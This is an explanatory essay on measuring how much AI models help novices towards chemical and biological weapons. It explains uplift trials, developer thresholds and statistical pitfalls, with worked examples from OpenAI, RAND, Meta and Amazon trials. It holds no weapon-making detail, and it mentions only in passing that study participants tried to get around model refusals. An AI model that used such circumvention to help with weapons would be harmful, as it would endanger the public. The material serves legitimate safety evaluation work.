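# How much measured uplift to novices should count as crossing a weapons threshold

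## What an uplift trial measures and what the thresholds say

In AI safety, uplift is how much access to an AI model improves a person's performance. The term is used mostly in connection with weapons. Since 2023, several of the largest AI developers have promised in published policies to strengthen their safeguards once a model gives untrained people real help towards a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The level of capability that triggers the stronger safeguards is called a threshold. To find out whether a model has reached it, developers and outside researchers run uplift trials, experiments in which some novices work with the model and others without it.

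These trials produce numbers, but the developers wrote their thresholds in words, mostly without a rule for getting from one to the other.

### How a trial works

The design of an uplift trial comes from medicine. The organisers recruit novices (each trial sets its own definition) and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets the model, usually along with internet access, while the control group gets only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task under the same time limit. Graders then score the work without knowing which group it came from, and the organisers calculate one result per group, such as the share of people who succeeded or the average score.

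Random assignment matters because people who choose to use the model differ from those who don't in other ways too. If the most motivated participants chose it, the effect of their motivation would look like help from the model. With random assignment, any remaining differences between the groups are due to chance, and statisticians can estimate how large those differences are likely to be. The trial needs a control group because some novices succeed with a search engine alone, and uplift is only the improvement over that group's results. Blind grading guards against a grader who expects the model to help and so scores its users' work more generously.

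Participants in these trials do a proxy task instead of making a weapon. The task may be a written plan or a laboratory procedure with harmless materials. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran a trial with written plans in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compared seven developers, groups of eight to ten contracted participants had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps. In groups that small, a single participant can change the group's result by ten percentage points or more. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was by then investing in laboratory trials. Its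 *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) mentions "wet lab" studies of how novices do on harmless proxy tasks.

Giving participants a model without safeguards makes sense, even though the public doesn't get one, because the thresholds concern what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Testing a model that refuses to answer would mostly measure how often it refuses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) prescribes the same approach, with a test version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users keep finding better ways to draw out what a model can do.

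A trial is also only one piece of the evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists uplift trials alongside automated tests, third-party assessments and red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's current novice threshold is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. OpenAI calls its counterpart "High" capability. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would develop its framework further, and it was still applying the framework in September, when it published *Path to Astra*. Google DeepMind's counterpart is "CBRN uplift level 1", in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

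| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much | Towards what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, novice threshold | people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "significantly help" | making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | not stated |
| OpenAI, High | "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | creating known biological or chemical threats | the tools of 2021 |
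| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" | CBRN reference scenarios | no generative AI |

Anthropic's threshold used to be called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), after the package of safeguards it triggered. The company no longer organizes its policy around these levels, though it still calls the protections ASL-3. The threshold is now called CB-1, a label that appears in *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on one of Anthropic's model cards. The October 2024 wording covered all CBRN weapons, whereas the present version covers only chemical and biological ones and adds the condition about catastrophic damage. Every revision in between has kept the phrase "significantly help", which is meant in the everyday sense, not the statistical one. Statistical significance depends partly on the size of the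 trial, so a very large trial can detect help too slight to matter and a small one can miss help that matters a great deal.

In OpenAI's phrase, "counterfactual" means that the novice could not have got the assistance otherwise, which a control group is meant to establish. (Whether people with today's internet are a fair stand-in for people with the tools of 2021 is a separate problem.) "Meaningful" doesn't specify how large the effect must be. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the threshold could be about enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The same trial result could be alarming on the first reading and reassuring on the second.

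OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, also defines its CBRN tiers in words, although OpenAI describes them as a system that "quantifies" capabilities against measures of uplift. A Tier 1 model gives "minimal advantage" over public information or "minor uplift" to experts, and Tier 2 repeats the High threshold word for word. At Tier 2, for example, the model's information resembles what a person would get from talking to a specialist, and it enables successful troubleshooting. These examples help somewhat, but no figure separates minor from meaningful uplift.

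Google bases its threshold on expected harm rather than on how much help a model gives. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so on a literal reading any increase in the chance of a severe attack, however tiny, would count. Google presumably does not mean that. In April 2026 it added a lower, "tracked" level for models that create a "material risk" of attacks with "significant but not severe harm", so classifying a model now depends more on how "material", "significant" and "severe" are interpreted. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

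These policies put no figure on the amount of help to a novice, although they use figures elsewhere. Anthropic defines its threshold for automated AI research partly as a doubling in the rate of AI progress, with a footnote on what doubling means. OpenAI defines one of its own thresholds as a generational model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also quantifies harm, with a systemic risk starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

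There is a decent case for leaving a number out of the thresholds. Trials differ in task, participants and length, so a number that suits one could be absurd for another. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI wants room for "holistic judgment", including judgment about how sound the evaluations were. It sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, but doesn't publish them in the framework. It classes laboratory studies with people, the most direct evidence about novices, as "deep dives", and mentions no such thresholds for them. This flexibility means that an outsider who has the full results of a trial still cannot work out whether the developer should have acted on them. Anthropic concedes a version of this point when it notes that one actor's idea of good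 risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

### One result, several answers

In a hypothetical trial with 100 novices in each group, 5 succeed without the model and 10 succeed with it.

The relative gain, or risk ratio, is one success rate divided by the other, so a rise from 5% to 10% gives a ratio of 2. The absolute gain is the difference between the rates, which here is 5 percentage points. A rise from 40% to 80% has the same relative gain but an absolute gain of 40 points.

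Neither figure allows for chance, which could have a large effect on the result when so few people succeeded. The p-value measures how easily chance alone could have produced a result at least this favourable to the model. Across both groups, 15 people succeeded. If the model made no difference, the same 15 would have succeeded in either group, and only random assignment decided how many of them were in the group with the model. Random assignment would put 10 or more of the 15 in that group about 14 times in 100, so the p-value is about 0.14. It is "one-sided" because it counts only outcomes at least this favourable to the model, not equally lopsided ones in the other direction. Researchers customarily call a result statistically significant when the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, most often 0.05.

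A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For a ratio, the usual calculation uses logarithms. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, and its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the estimate, is √(1/5 − 1/100 + 1/10 − 1/100), or about 0.53. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side and converting back gives an interval from about 0.7 to 5.6. The corresponding interval for the absolute gain is roughly −2 to +12 points. The data are therefore consistent with the model making novices either slightly less likely to succeed or about five times as likely.

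Whether this model has crossed a threshold depends on how the threshold is defined. If crossing requires a statistically significant result, the model has not crossed, since the p-value of 0.14 is well above 0.05. If it requires at least a doubling, the model has barely crossed. (Anthropic attached numerical thresholds of this relative kind to its own trial in 2025, though not in the policy itself.) If the threshold is an absolute gain, the model has crossed one set at one extra success per hundred people but not one set at ten. A developer that cared only about the critical step, the stage at which failure ends the whole attempt, could not answer yet, because the totals do not show where the 185 people who failed went wrong. The answers on ratio and gain use the best estimates, but the intervals are wide enough that the true ratio could be above or below 2, and the true gain could be anywhere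 from under one percentage point to over ten.

The developers' wording does not determine which of these answers is right. Doubling someone's chance of success sounds like significant help, but 90 of the 100 people who had the model still failed, so a sceptic could fairly question whether the assistance was meaningful.

### The smallest uplift of concern

A figure for how much uplift would be enough is missing. This figure, the smallest uplift of concern, would be the smallest true effect that justifies the safeguards tied to the threshold. Its counterpart in medical statistics is the smallest benefit that would make a treatment worth its side effects and cost. Without it, one can't tell whether a measured ratio of 2 shows that the true effect is larger than the smallest uplift of concern, shows that it is smaller, or leaves the matter open.

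An uplift trial estimates how much novices' performance improves. Even a large, careful trial can't establish how much improvement warrants action, because that depends on facts about the world outside the trial and on a value judgment.

A rough calculation shows why. The expected extra harm from a model without safeguards is roughly the number of people who would attempt an attack, times the absolute increase in their chance of success, times the harm from each success. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 untrained people make an attempt over a decade and each success would kill 5,000. One percentage point of uplift then means 0.2 additional successful attacks and 1,000 additional deaths in expectation. If only 2 people try, the same uplift means 100 additional expected deaths. The trial data would be identical in both cases, but the smallest uplift of concern would be ten times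 larger in the second, assuming the safeguards cost the same and stop the same share of attacks.

A trial cannot measure how many people would attempt to build a weapon, because the organisers recruit the participants and set all of them to work. A model might also lead more people to try, which would raise the danger without changing anyone's chance of success, so a comparison of success rates would not detect it. OpenAI's description of the risk behind the High threshold covers this effect, since it refers to the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks. Results on a proxy task must also be extrapolated to a real weapon, and OpenAI acknowledges that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get from one end of the process to the other.

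The safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI said in 2025 that its approach is to give the general public high-level answers on sensitive biology and withhold detailed laboratory guidance. As a result, some students and researchers with honest purposes will get worse answers. How many expected deaths it takes to outweigh that is a value judgment, and two developers who agreed on every number above could still decide differently.

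So somebody has to choose the figure, and the timing matters, because a developer that waits for the results can always choose a threshold that gives the result it prefers. With 5 successes against 10, this would be easy to do.

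## Statistical significance as the test

The simplest way to turn a trial into a decision is to say that a model has crossed the threshold if the people who had it did significantly better than the control group, and hasn't crossed if they didn't. Readers of the first uplift trials often applied this rule without spelling it out. The reasoning behind it goes like this:

1. Stronger safeguards have costs, so a developer should impose them only when it has evidence that the model helps novices.
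2. A better result in the group with the model is evidence of help only if chance is an unlikely explanation.
3. A significance test shows whether chance is an unlikely explanation.
4. So if the difference isn't significant, the developer has no evidence of help, and the model hasn't crossed.

The rule is attractive because nobody has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack or decide how much help is too much. A developer that sets the significance level in advance also can't change it after seeing an awkward result.

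The first premise is reasonable as long as "evidence" doesn't mean proof. People evacuate buildings on evidence that wouldn't satisfy a journal referee, because waiting for more could be dangerous. Under the second and third premises, a trial either has evidence or lacks it, but a p-value of 0.06 is nearly as much evidence as one of 0.04. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for trials of this kind, advises researchers to read p-values on a continuous scale and to drop the labels "significant" and "nonsignificant".

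These are complaints about emphasis, and someone could accept them all and still use the rule as a rough guide. The fourth step is worse because it doesn't follow from the other three. In the invented trial with 5 successes against 10, the p-value was 0.14, but the data were also consistent with the model making novices five times as likely to succeed. A nonsignificant result therefore doesn't rule out that the model helped.

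People make this mistake with real trials. The research organisation RAND had 15 small teams plan biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some without, and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that RAND then concluded that chatbots don't make a biological attack by a non-state group any more likely, but a trial with 15 teams is too small to establish such a general claim.

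### OpenAI's GPT-4 trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, whose result depended on the statistical method OpenAI used. The company recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, making four groups of 25. The students were the closest to novices, but they were older and better educated than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25.

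OpenAI divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each participant answered one written task for each stage and did no laboratory work. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and based each on a different biological agent so that no participant would learn how to make any one weapon from start to finish. A session could last five hours, but most participants needed about three.

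OpenAI used five measures. Graders who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether they contained the key steps), completeness (whether they contained the necessary detail) and innovation. The other two were time taken and participants' own ratings of difficulty.

With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 higher for the students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for the experts and 0.41 higher for the students. GPT-4 had no clear effect on the other three measures.

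The gap between the experts' 0.88 and the students' 0.25 could come from expertise, from the model's safeguards or from both, because the two groups used different versions of the model. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, and some of them spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, against about 1% of the experts'. Novice thresholds concern people like the students, and since the students had the less helpful version, 0.25 is probably too low.

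To judge whether the gains mattered in practice, OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, a level it treated as cause for increased concern. The mean alone doesn't show whether many people did slightly better or a few did much better, and the second case may be more worrying. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with the model than without it, but none of these differences was significant either.

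OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive, and that the research version may improve experts' access to dangerous information. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, dropped some of this caution when it reported, under the headline *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, that the model posed "negligible additional risk".

### Correcting for many comparisons

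OpenAI ran a separate significance test for each combination of measure, task and cohort. It doesn't give the total, but five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests. Running that many raises the chance that at least one result will appear significant even if the model gave no uplift.

At the usual significance level of 0.05, a test of a model that makes no difference has a 5% chance of coming out significant. If a researcher runs n independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is nearly 10% for two tests and about 40% for ten. For 50 tests it is 92%, so a researcher who ran that many on a useless model and reported only the significant results would very likely report a false positive.

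The Bonferroni correction limits false positives across multiple tests by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 tests and a significance level of 0.05, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.001. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 50 × 0.001, or 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. In a reasonably large sample, an observed difference has to be about 1.6 standard errors to pass a one-sided test at 0.05, and about 3.1 to pass at 0.001. A true effect that the uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time would pass the corrected test only about 27% of the time.

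The correction is also stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated. *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling* explains that it doesn't account for correlation between tests. OpenAI's tests must have been substantially correlated, since the same people did all five tasks and an answer with more of the right steps will usually also look more complete.

None of OpenAI's differences survived the correction. In a footnote, however, the company says that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that and so hadn't needed to correct. (The footnote gives no p-value, and doesn't make clear whether it means the experts, the students or both.)

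This is a problem for the significance rule because the same answers from the same 100 people would put GPT-4 on one side of the threshold or the other, depending on how many other outcomes OpenAI measured. OpenAI also measured innovation and perceived difficulty and found no significant effect on either, but including them made its accuracy result less likely to count as significant. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could get one by measuring more outcomes.

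### The argument over OpenAI's analysis

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, attacked OpenAI's use of the Bonferroni correction in his newsletter. He argued that the correction is meant for "fishing expeditions", in which a scientist with no particular hypothesis tries many correlations and reports the one that worked. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that the model makes people more accurate, and could have tested it with one test of overall accuracy, which would have needed no correction. Marcus thought OpenAI had, probably by accident, understated a result that the public should worry about.

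There is good reason in general to correct for multiple comparisons. *Addressing Common Misuses and Pitfalls of P values in Biomedical Research* gives the example of cancer studies that test tens of thousands of genetic features one at a time. If 10,000 of them have nothing to do with cancer, about 500 will still be significant at 0.05 by chance. OpenAI sensibly ran many tests to see which stages the model helped with, but a claim such as "GPT-4 helps experts with formulation" needs the correction because it picks one result out of many.

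Marcus himself makes a claim of that kind. He points out that 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 on the formulation task, compared with only 1 of the 25 without it, so experts were four times as likely to succeed with the model. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, random assignment would put at least four of those five experts in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus also singled out formulation after seeing the results for five tasks and two cohorts.

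He also notes that more experts reached the cut-off with the model than without it on all five tasks, and compares this to five coins all landing tails, which happens 1 time in 32. But the tasks weren't independent, because if random assignment happened to put slightly better experts in the GPT-4 group, they would tend to do better on all five. The probability of getting a result like this by chance must therefore be higher than 1 in 32, though it's hard to say by how much.

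Marcus seems to be right about overall accuracy. The number of tests to correct for should match the number of results that would lead to action. A developer that would strengthen its safeguards after any one of 50 significant results has 50 chances of a false alarm and should correct for all of them, while one that would act only on total accuracy has one chance and needs no correction. OpenAI described the trial as a "tripwire" for whether a model increases access to dangerous information, which is closer to the second case. But OpenAI doesn't report having chosen total accuracy before it saw the results, and after the fact anyone can find a test that would have been significant. The result in the footnote is decent evidence that GPT-4 helped people write more accurate answers, but it would be stronger if the test had been chosen beforehand.

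### Choosing the outcome in advance

Marcus wanted a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test, which the researchers would commit to publicly before they started. This would end the argument, because nobody could dispute the number of tests. Committing to a single test in advance is also ordinary practice in medicine. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, which a dentistry journal's advisers wrote for its contributors, calls for "only one pre-specified primary outcome" per trial.

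Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested for statistically significant uplift in a laboratory trial with 153 novices, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They found no significant difference in their primary outcome, completion of a core sequence of three tasks (p = 0.759). They treated the individual tasks as secondary outcomes and didn't correct for multiple comparisons, arguing that each task reflected a distinct skill and that correction would be "overly conservative".

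Whether to correct for multiple comparisons would have mattered a lot if a secondary outcome could have triggered the threshold. For cell culture, the p-value was 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among those who attended nearly every session. The second figure is significant at 0.05 but not at 0.0125, the corrected level for four secondary tasks, so the GPT-4 argument could have recurred. The researchers avoided this by specifying the main outcome in advance.

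A commitment of this kind doesn't guarantee a good choice of outcome. If a model helps a lot at one stage and hardly at all at the others, that help may not show up in a total across the stages. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* allows a combined score if the researchers justify the weights beforehand, and recommends that they also state in advance how large an effect would matter in practice.

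### Which mistake costs more

A significance level limits how often a developer treats a safe model as dangerous (a false alarm), but not how often it treats a dangerous model as safe (a missed crossing). The rate of missed crossings depends on the size of the trial and of the effect.

In 2024, OpenAI wrote that in evaluations of model risk "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives", and that many modern statistical methods are designed mainly to avoid false positives. Yet it applied a correction that reduces false alarms but misses more crossings. *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* calls it "absurd" to make that trade without some estimate of how serious and how common each error is. OpenAI had at least a rough view of which error was more serious, and that view was a reason to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer crossings.

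Researchers still disagree about how strict the significance test should be. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want uplift trials to reverse the usual priorities by keeping the significance level at 0.05, correcting leniently for multiple comparisons, and reporting p-values both with and without correction. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. A result with a p-value of 0.02 would be significant at the first level but not at the second.

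The stricter level of 0.005 makes sense for a claim that other researchers will build on. But a developer has to decide what to do until better evidence arrives, and that level would let too many dangerous models through. In any case, the fourth step of the argument isn't supported by the guidelines, which state that a nonsignificant result doesn't imply the absence of an effect.

A more lenient significance level also produces more false alarms. At a level of 0.20, a developer that tested four harmless models a year, once each, would have at least one false alarm in 59% of years. The right level depends on how much worse it is to miss a crossing than to raise a false alarm, and no statistical convention can settle that.

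### When a trivial effect is significant

A significance rule can also count too small an uplift as crossing the threshold. Walsh pointed out that the differences in score in both the OpenAI and the RAND trials could have been significant with many more participants. With enough participants, much smaller differences could also have been significant.

Suppose that scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, an invented figure. The table gives the smallest observed gain that would be significant in a one-sided test.

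| People in each group | One test | 50 tests, with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.71 points | 1.39 points |
| 100 | 0.35 points | 0.66 points |
| 2,500 | 0.07 points | 0.13 points |

With 2,500 people in each group, a gain of less than a tenth of a point would put a model over the threshold. A difference that small seems unlikely to change what anyone could build. Trials of this size exist. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed researchers about 16 uplift studies in biology, software and other fields. The largest study had nearly 5,000 participants, although the median was 110.

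The obvious fix is to require a minimum effect size as well as statistical significance. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* to test an unreleased model at Amazon. Their 527 participants, who had at most some undergraduate training in the relevant field, wrote attack plans that experts scored on a range of measures. Uplift counted as material if the gain on at least one measure was significant at 5% after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of that measure's scale. The gain had to meet both conditions when people who planned with the model were compared with people who planned without it, and again when people's original plans were compared with the versions they revised with the model a day later.

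Only the radiological plans met the standard. Amazon added safeguards in that area, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when the company retested it.

The size requirement stops trivial effects from counting, but the rule still treats an insignificant result as no crossing. Requiring success in two comparisons makes missed crossings more likely. A model whose true effect was exactly 10% of the scale would also fall short of the size requirement about half the time in each comparison, by chance. Significance also doesn't rule out explanations other than chance, such as extra time. The people who revised their plans had a second day as well as the model, and no group had a second day without it.

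The 10% figure also means very different things on different measures. For the estimated probability that a plan would cause mass casualties, it means a rise of ten percentage points. Among biological plans made with the model's help, the lowest average estimate was 2.6%, so that estimate could not have risen by the ten points needed to trigger the rule, even if the model had raised it from almost zero.

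## Statistical power: what the trials could have detected

A nonsignificant result is reassuring only if the trial would probably have found an effect large enough to matter. A trial's power is the probability that it will detect such an effect if the effect exists. A trial with 80% power will miss the effect one time in five. A trial with 20% power will miss it four times in five, so a null result is likely whether or not the model helps.

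### What determines power

Power depends on the number of people in each group, the baseline (how well people do without the model), the true size of the effect and the significance level. A trial's power therefore has to be stated for a particular effect size.

For average scores, the calculation goes like this. Suppose each group has n people and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). In a one-sided test at 5%, the observed difference has to be at least 1.645 standard errors to count as significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. To clear the bar 80% of the time, the true difference δ has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 in total. Rearranging gives the standard formula:

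n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ² / δ²

With 25 people per group, as in OpenAI's 2024 trial, the smallest difference the trial can detect with 80% power is about 0.7 standard deviations. A gain of that size would lift a typical novice above about 76% of the control group. If a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests cuts the significance level to 0.1%, the critical value rises from 1.645 to 3.09 and the smallest detectable difference rises to about 1.1 standard deviations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems, calls the smallest detectable difference the minimum detectable effect and recommends calculating it before commissioning an evaluation. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

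When the outcome is success or failure, the spread depends on the success rates themselves. If p₁ is the rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, the formula becomes:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to automated tests of models. It reports that detecting a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per group, the same number this formula gives.

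In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the control group completed the core tasks. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 250 people per group, but the trial had only 153 participants in total. Detecting a gain of ten percentage points takes about 125 per group. The required sample sizes are very different at other baseline rates.

| Success rate without the model | People per group to detect a doubling | People per group to detect a gain of 10 points |
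|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,820 | about 70 |
| 6.6% | about 250 | about 125 |
| 20% | about 60 | about 230 |
| 40% | about 15 | about 300 |

(The formula is only approximate when a group is likely to have just a handful of successes or failures.)

A doubling in the success rate takes a much larger trial to detect on a hard task, where hardly anyone succeeds unaided, than on an easier one, because the absolute change is smaller. So a developer can't decide how many people to recruit until it has chosen both the measure and the smallest uplift of concern. The invented trial, with 100 novices per group, would have had only about a 38% chance of detecting a true doubling from 5%, and it needed about 340 per group.

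Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement. From a baseline of 6.6%, a trial with about 44 people per group would meet that standard for a fivefold improvement. But it would have only a 27% chance of detecting a doubling, so a null result would give little reassurance to anyone who thinks a doubling is dangerous.

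### RAND's red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial in which 45 researchers, in 15 teams of three, played groups planning a biological attack. The four scenarios included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. RAND didn't name the models, which were available in the summer of 2023.

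In the main comparison, four of these 12 teams wrote plans without a model and eight wrote plans with one. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models, so most of these teams were better prepared than the novices in the developers' thresholds. Three extra teams, all with a chatbot, worked on one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and the third was highly skilled with chatbots but had no background in biology or operations.

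Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans on a scale from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They explained their highest and lowest scores to each other before giving final ones. RAND then combined the biological and operational feasibility scores into a viability score using the geometric mean, which penalises a plan that is weak on either side. A plan with two 3s gets a 3, while a plan with a 5 and a 1 gets 2.2.

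| Access | Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | | |
| LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 | −1.8 to +2.0 |
| LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 | −1.6 to +0.5 |
| Either model | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 | −1.2 to +0.8 |

The intervals, calculated from the individual team scores that RAND published, are wide because each group had very few teams and their scores varied a lot.

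### Why the team is the unit

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of early evidence, lists a sample size of 45 for RAND's study and 100 for OpenAI's trial. Comparing these numbers overstates the relative size of RAND's study, because OpenAI's participants each wrote their own answers, while RAND's worked in teams of three that each produced one plan and received one score. If a team had a bad idea in the first week, all three members did badly.

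Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a team and ρ is the correlation between teammates' results. If teammates had written separate plans with a correlation of 0.5, the 36 people in the main comparison would have carried as much information as 18 independent people. With a single shared score per team, ρ is 1, and they carry as much as 12. Analysing them as 36 independent people would make the standard error too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Having eight experts score each plan makes its score more reliable but doesn't increase the number of teams.

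With so few teams, a single team can strongly affect the results. One of the four internet-only teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and received the lowest score in the control group. Without that team, the control average would have been 3.70 instead of 3.52. In the scenario with the extra teams, the three that used LLM B scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. The plan that scored 5.24 had only four graders and skipped the discussion stage, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that who was on a team probably mattered much more than whether it had a chatbot.

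### Did the models leave the risk unchanged?

In its summary, RAND says the models "did not measurably change" the operational risk of an attack. This is literally true, since RAND found no clear change, but readers could take it to mean that the models had no effect on risk, which the study was too small to show.

Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point in viability, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. The 1.0 figure is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant in RAND's two-sided test. A true effect of that size would have produced a significant result only about half the time. For 80% power, the true effect would have had to be about 1.4 points, or 1.2 in a one-sided test.

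The tenfold figure seems too low as well. An effect of 1.0 is about four and a half times as large as one of 0.22, and the required sample grows with the square of that ratio, so RAND would have needed closer to twenty times as many teams. But the sample should be large enough to detect the smallest uplift of concern, which RAND didn't specify. The 0.22 is just the difference RAND happened to observe, and it went in the reassuring direction.

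The poor quality of all the plans is a better defence of RAND's conclusion than its p-value. The upper end of the interval for the two models combined is a gain of 0.8 points, which would raise the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, still well below the 7 at which a plan starts to count as satisfactory on RAND's scale. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that a test can be too small to detect a difference between two conditions and still large enough to put a limit on how bad one of them is.

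RAND's limit isn't very tight, however. None of the 11 teams with a chatbot produced a satisfactory plan, but if 24% of such teams were capable of one, all 11 would still fail about 5% of the time. The study therefore can't exclude success rates up to about 24%. For LLM A alone, the interval for the average gain extends to 2 points. Teams with LLM A also did as well as or better than the internet-only team on operational feasibility in all four scenarios, with an average gain of 0.88 points (p = 0.14). RAND reasonably points out that this might be chance, since it was one of four comparisons across two models and two kinds of feasibility, but a larger trial could have settled whether it was.

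The chat logs are separate evidence supporting RAND's view of these particular models. RAND found no output that gave a team critical information it couldn't have found online, and most teams with LLM A complained that it refused to answer detailed questions. This is a decent reason to think the public chatbots of 2023 added little. But RAND tested the models only with their safeguards on, so this evidence doesn't justify its stronger statement that planning such an attack lay "beyond the capability frontier" of those models. Mouton and colleagues concede elsewhere that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

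### Meta's Llama 3 trial

Meta reported a similar null result for its own models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. In some teams, neither member had formal training, and in others, both had some training and practical experience. Control teams had the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts scored each plan at four stages of an attack, on measures such as accuracy, detail and the chance of success, and Meta pooled these scores into one.

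Meta found "no significant uplift" and assessed the risk from releasing the models as low. It says a preliminary study included a "robust power analysis" showing that the sample was large enough. Whether a sample is large enough depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect, but Meta doesn't report that size, the number of teams, the scores or their spread. The trial could have detected a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations with 10 teams per group, or about 0.5 with 50 per group, and an outsider can't tell which is closer to the real figure.

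Meta adds that the result held when it analysed its two model sizes separately, and chemical and biological attacks separately. Each of these analyses uses only part of the sample, and halving the number of teams in each group raises the minimum detectable effect by about 40%. A null result in a subgroup is therefore weaker evidence than a null result overall.

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published tests of whether models help people with harmful tasks. They could give no sample size for four of them, including Meta's trial of attack planning. Two others, both by Anthropic, had ten and eight people per group and found no significant difference. Trials that small can reliably detect only differences of more than a standard deviation.

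### The Los Alamos pilot

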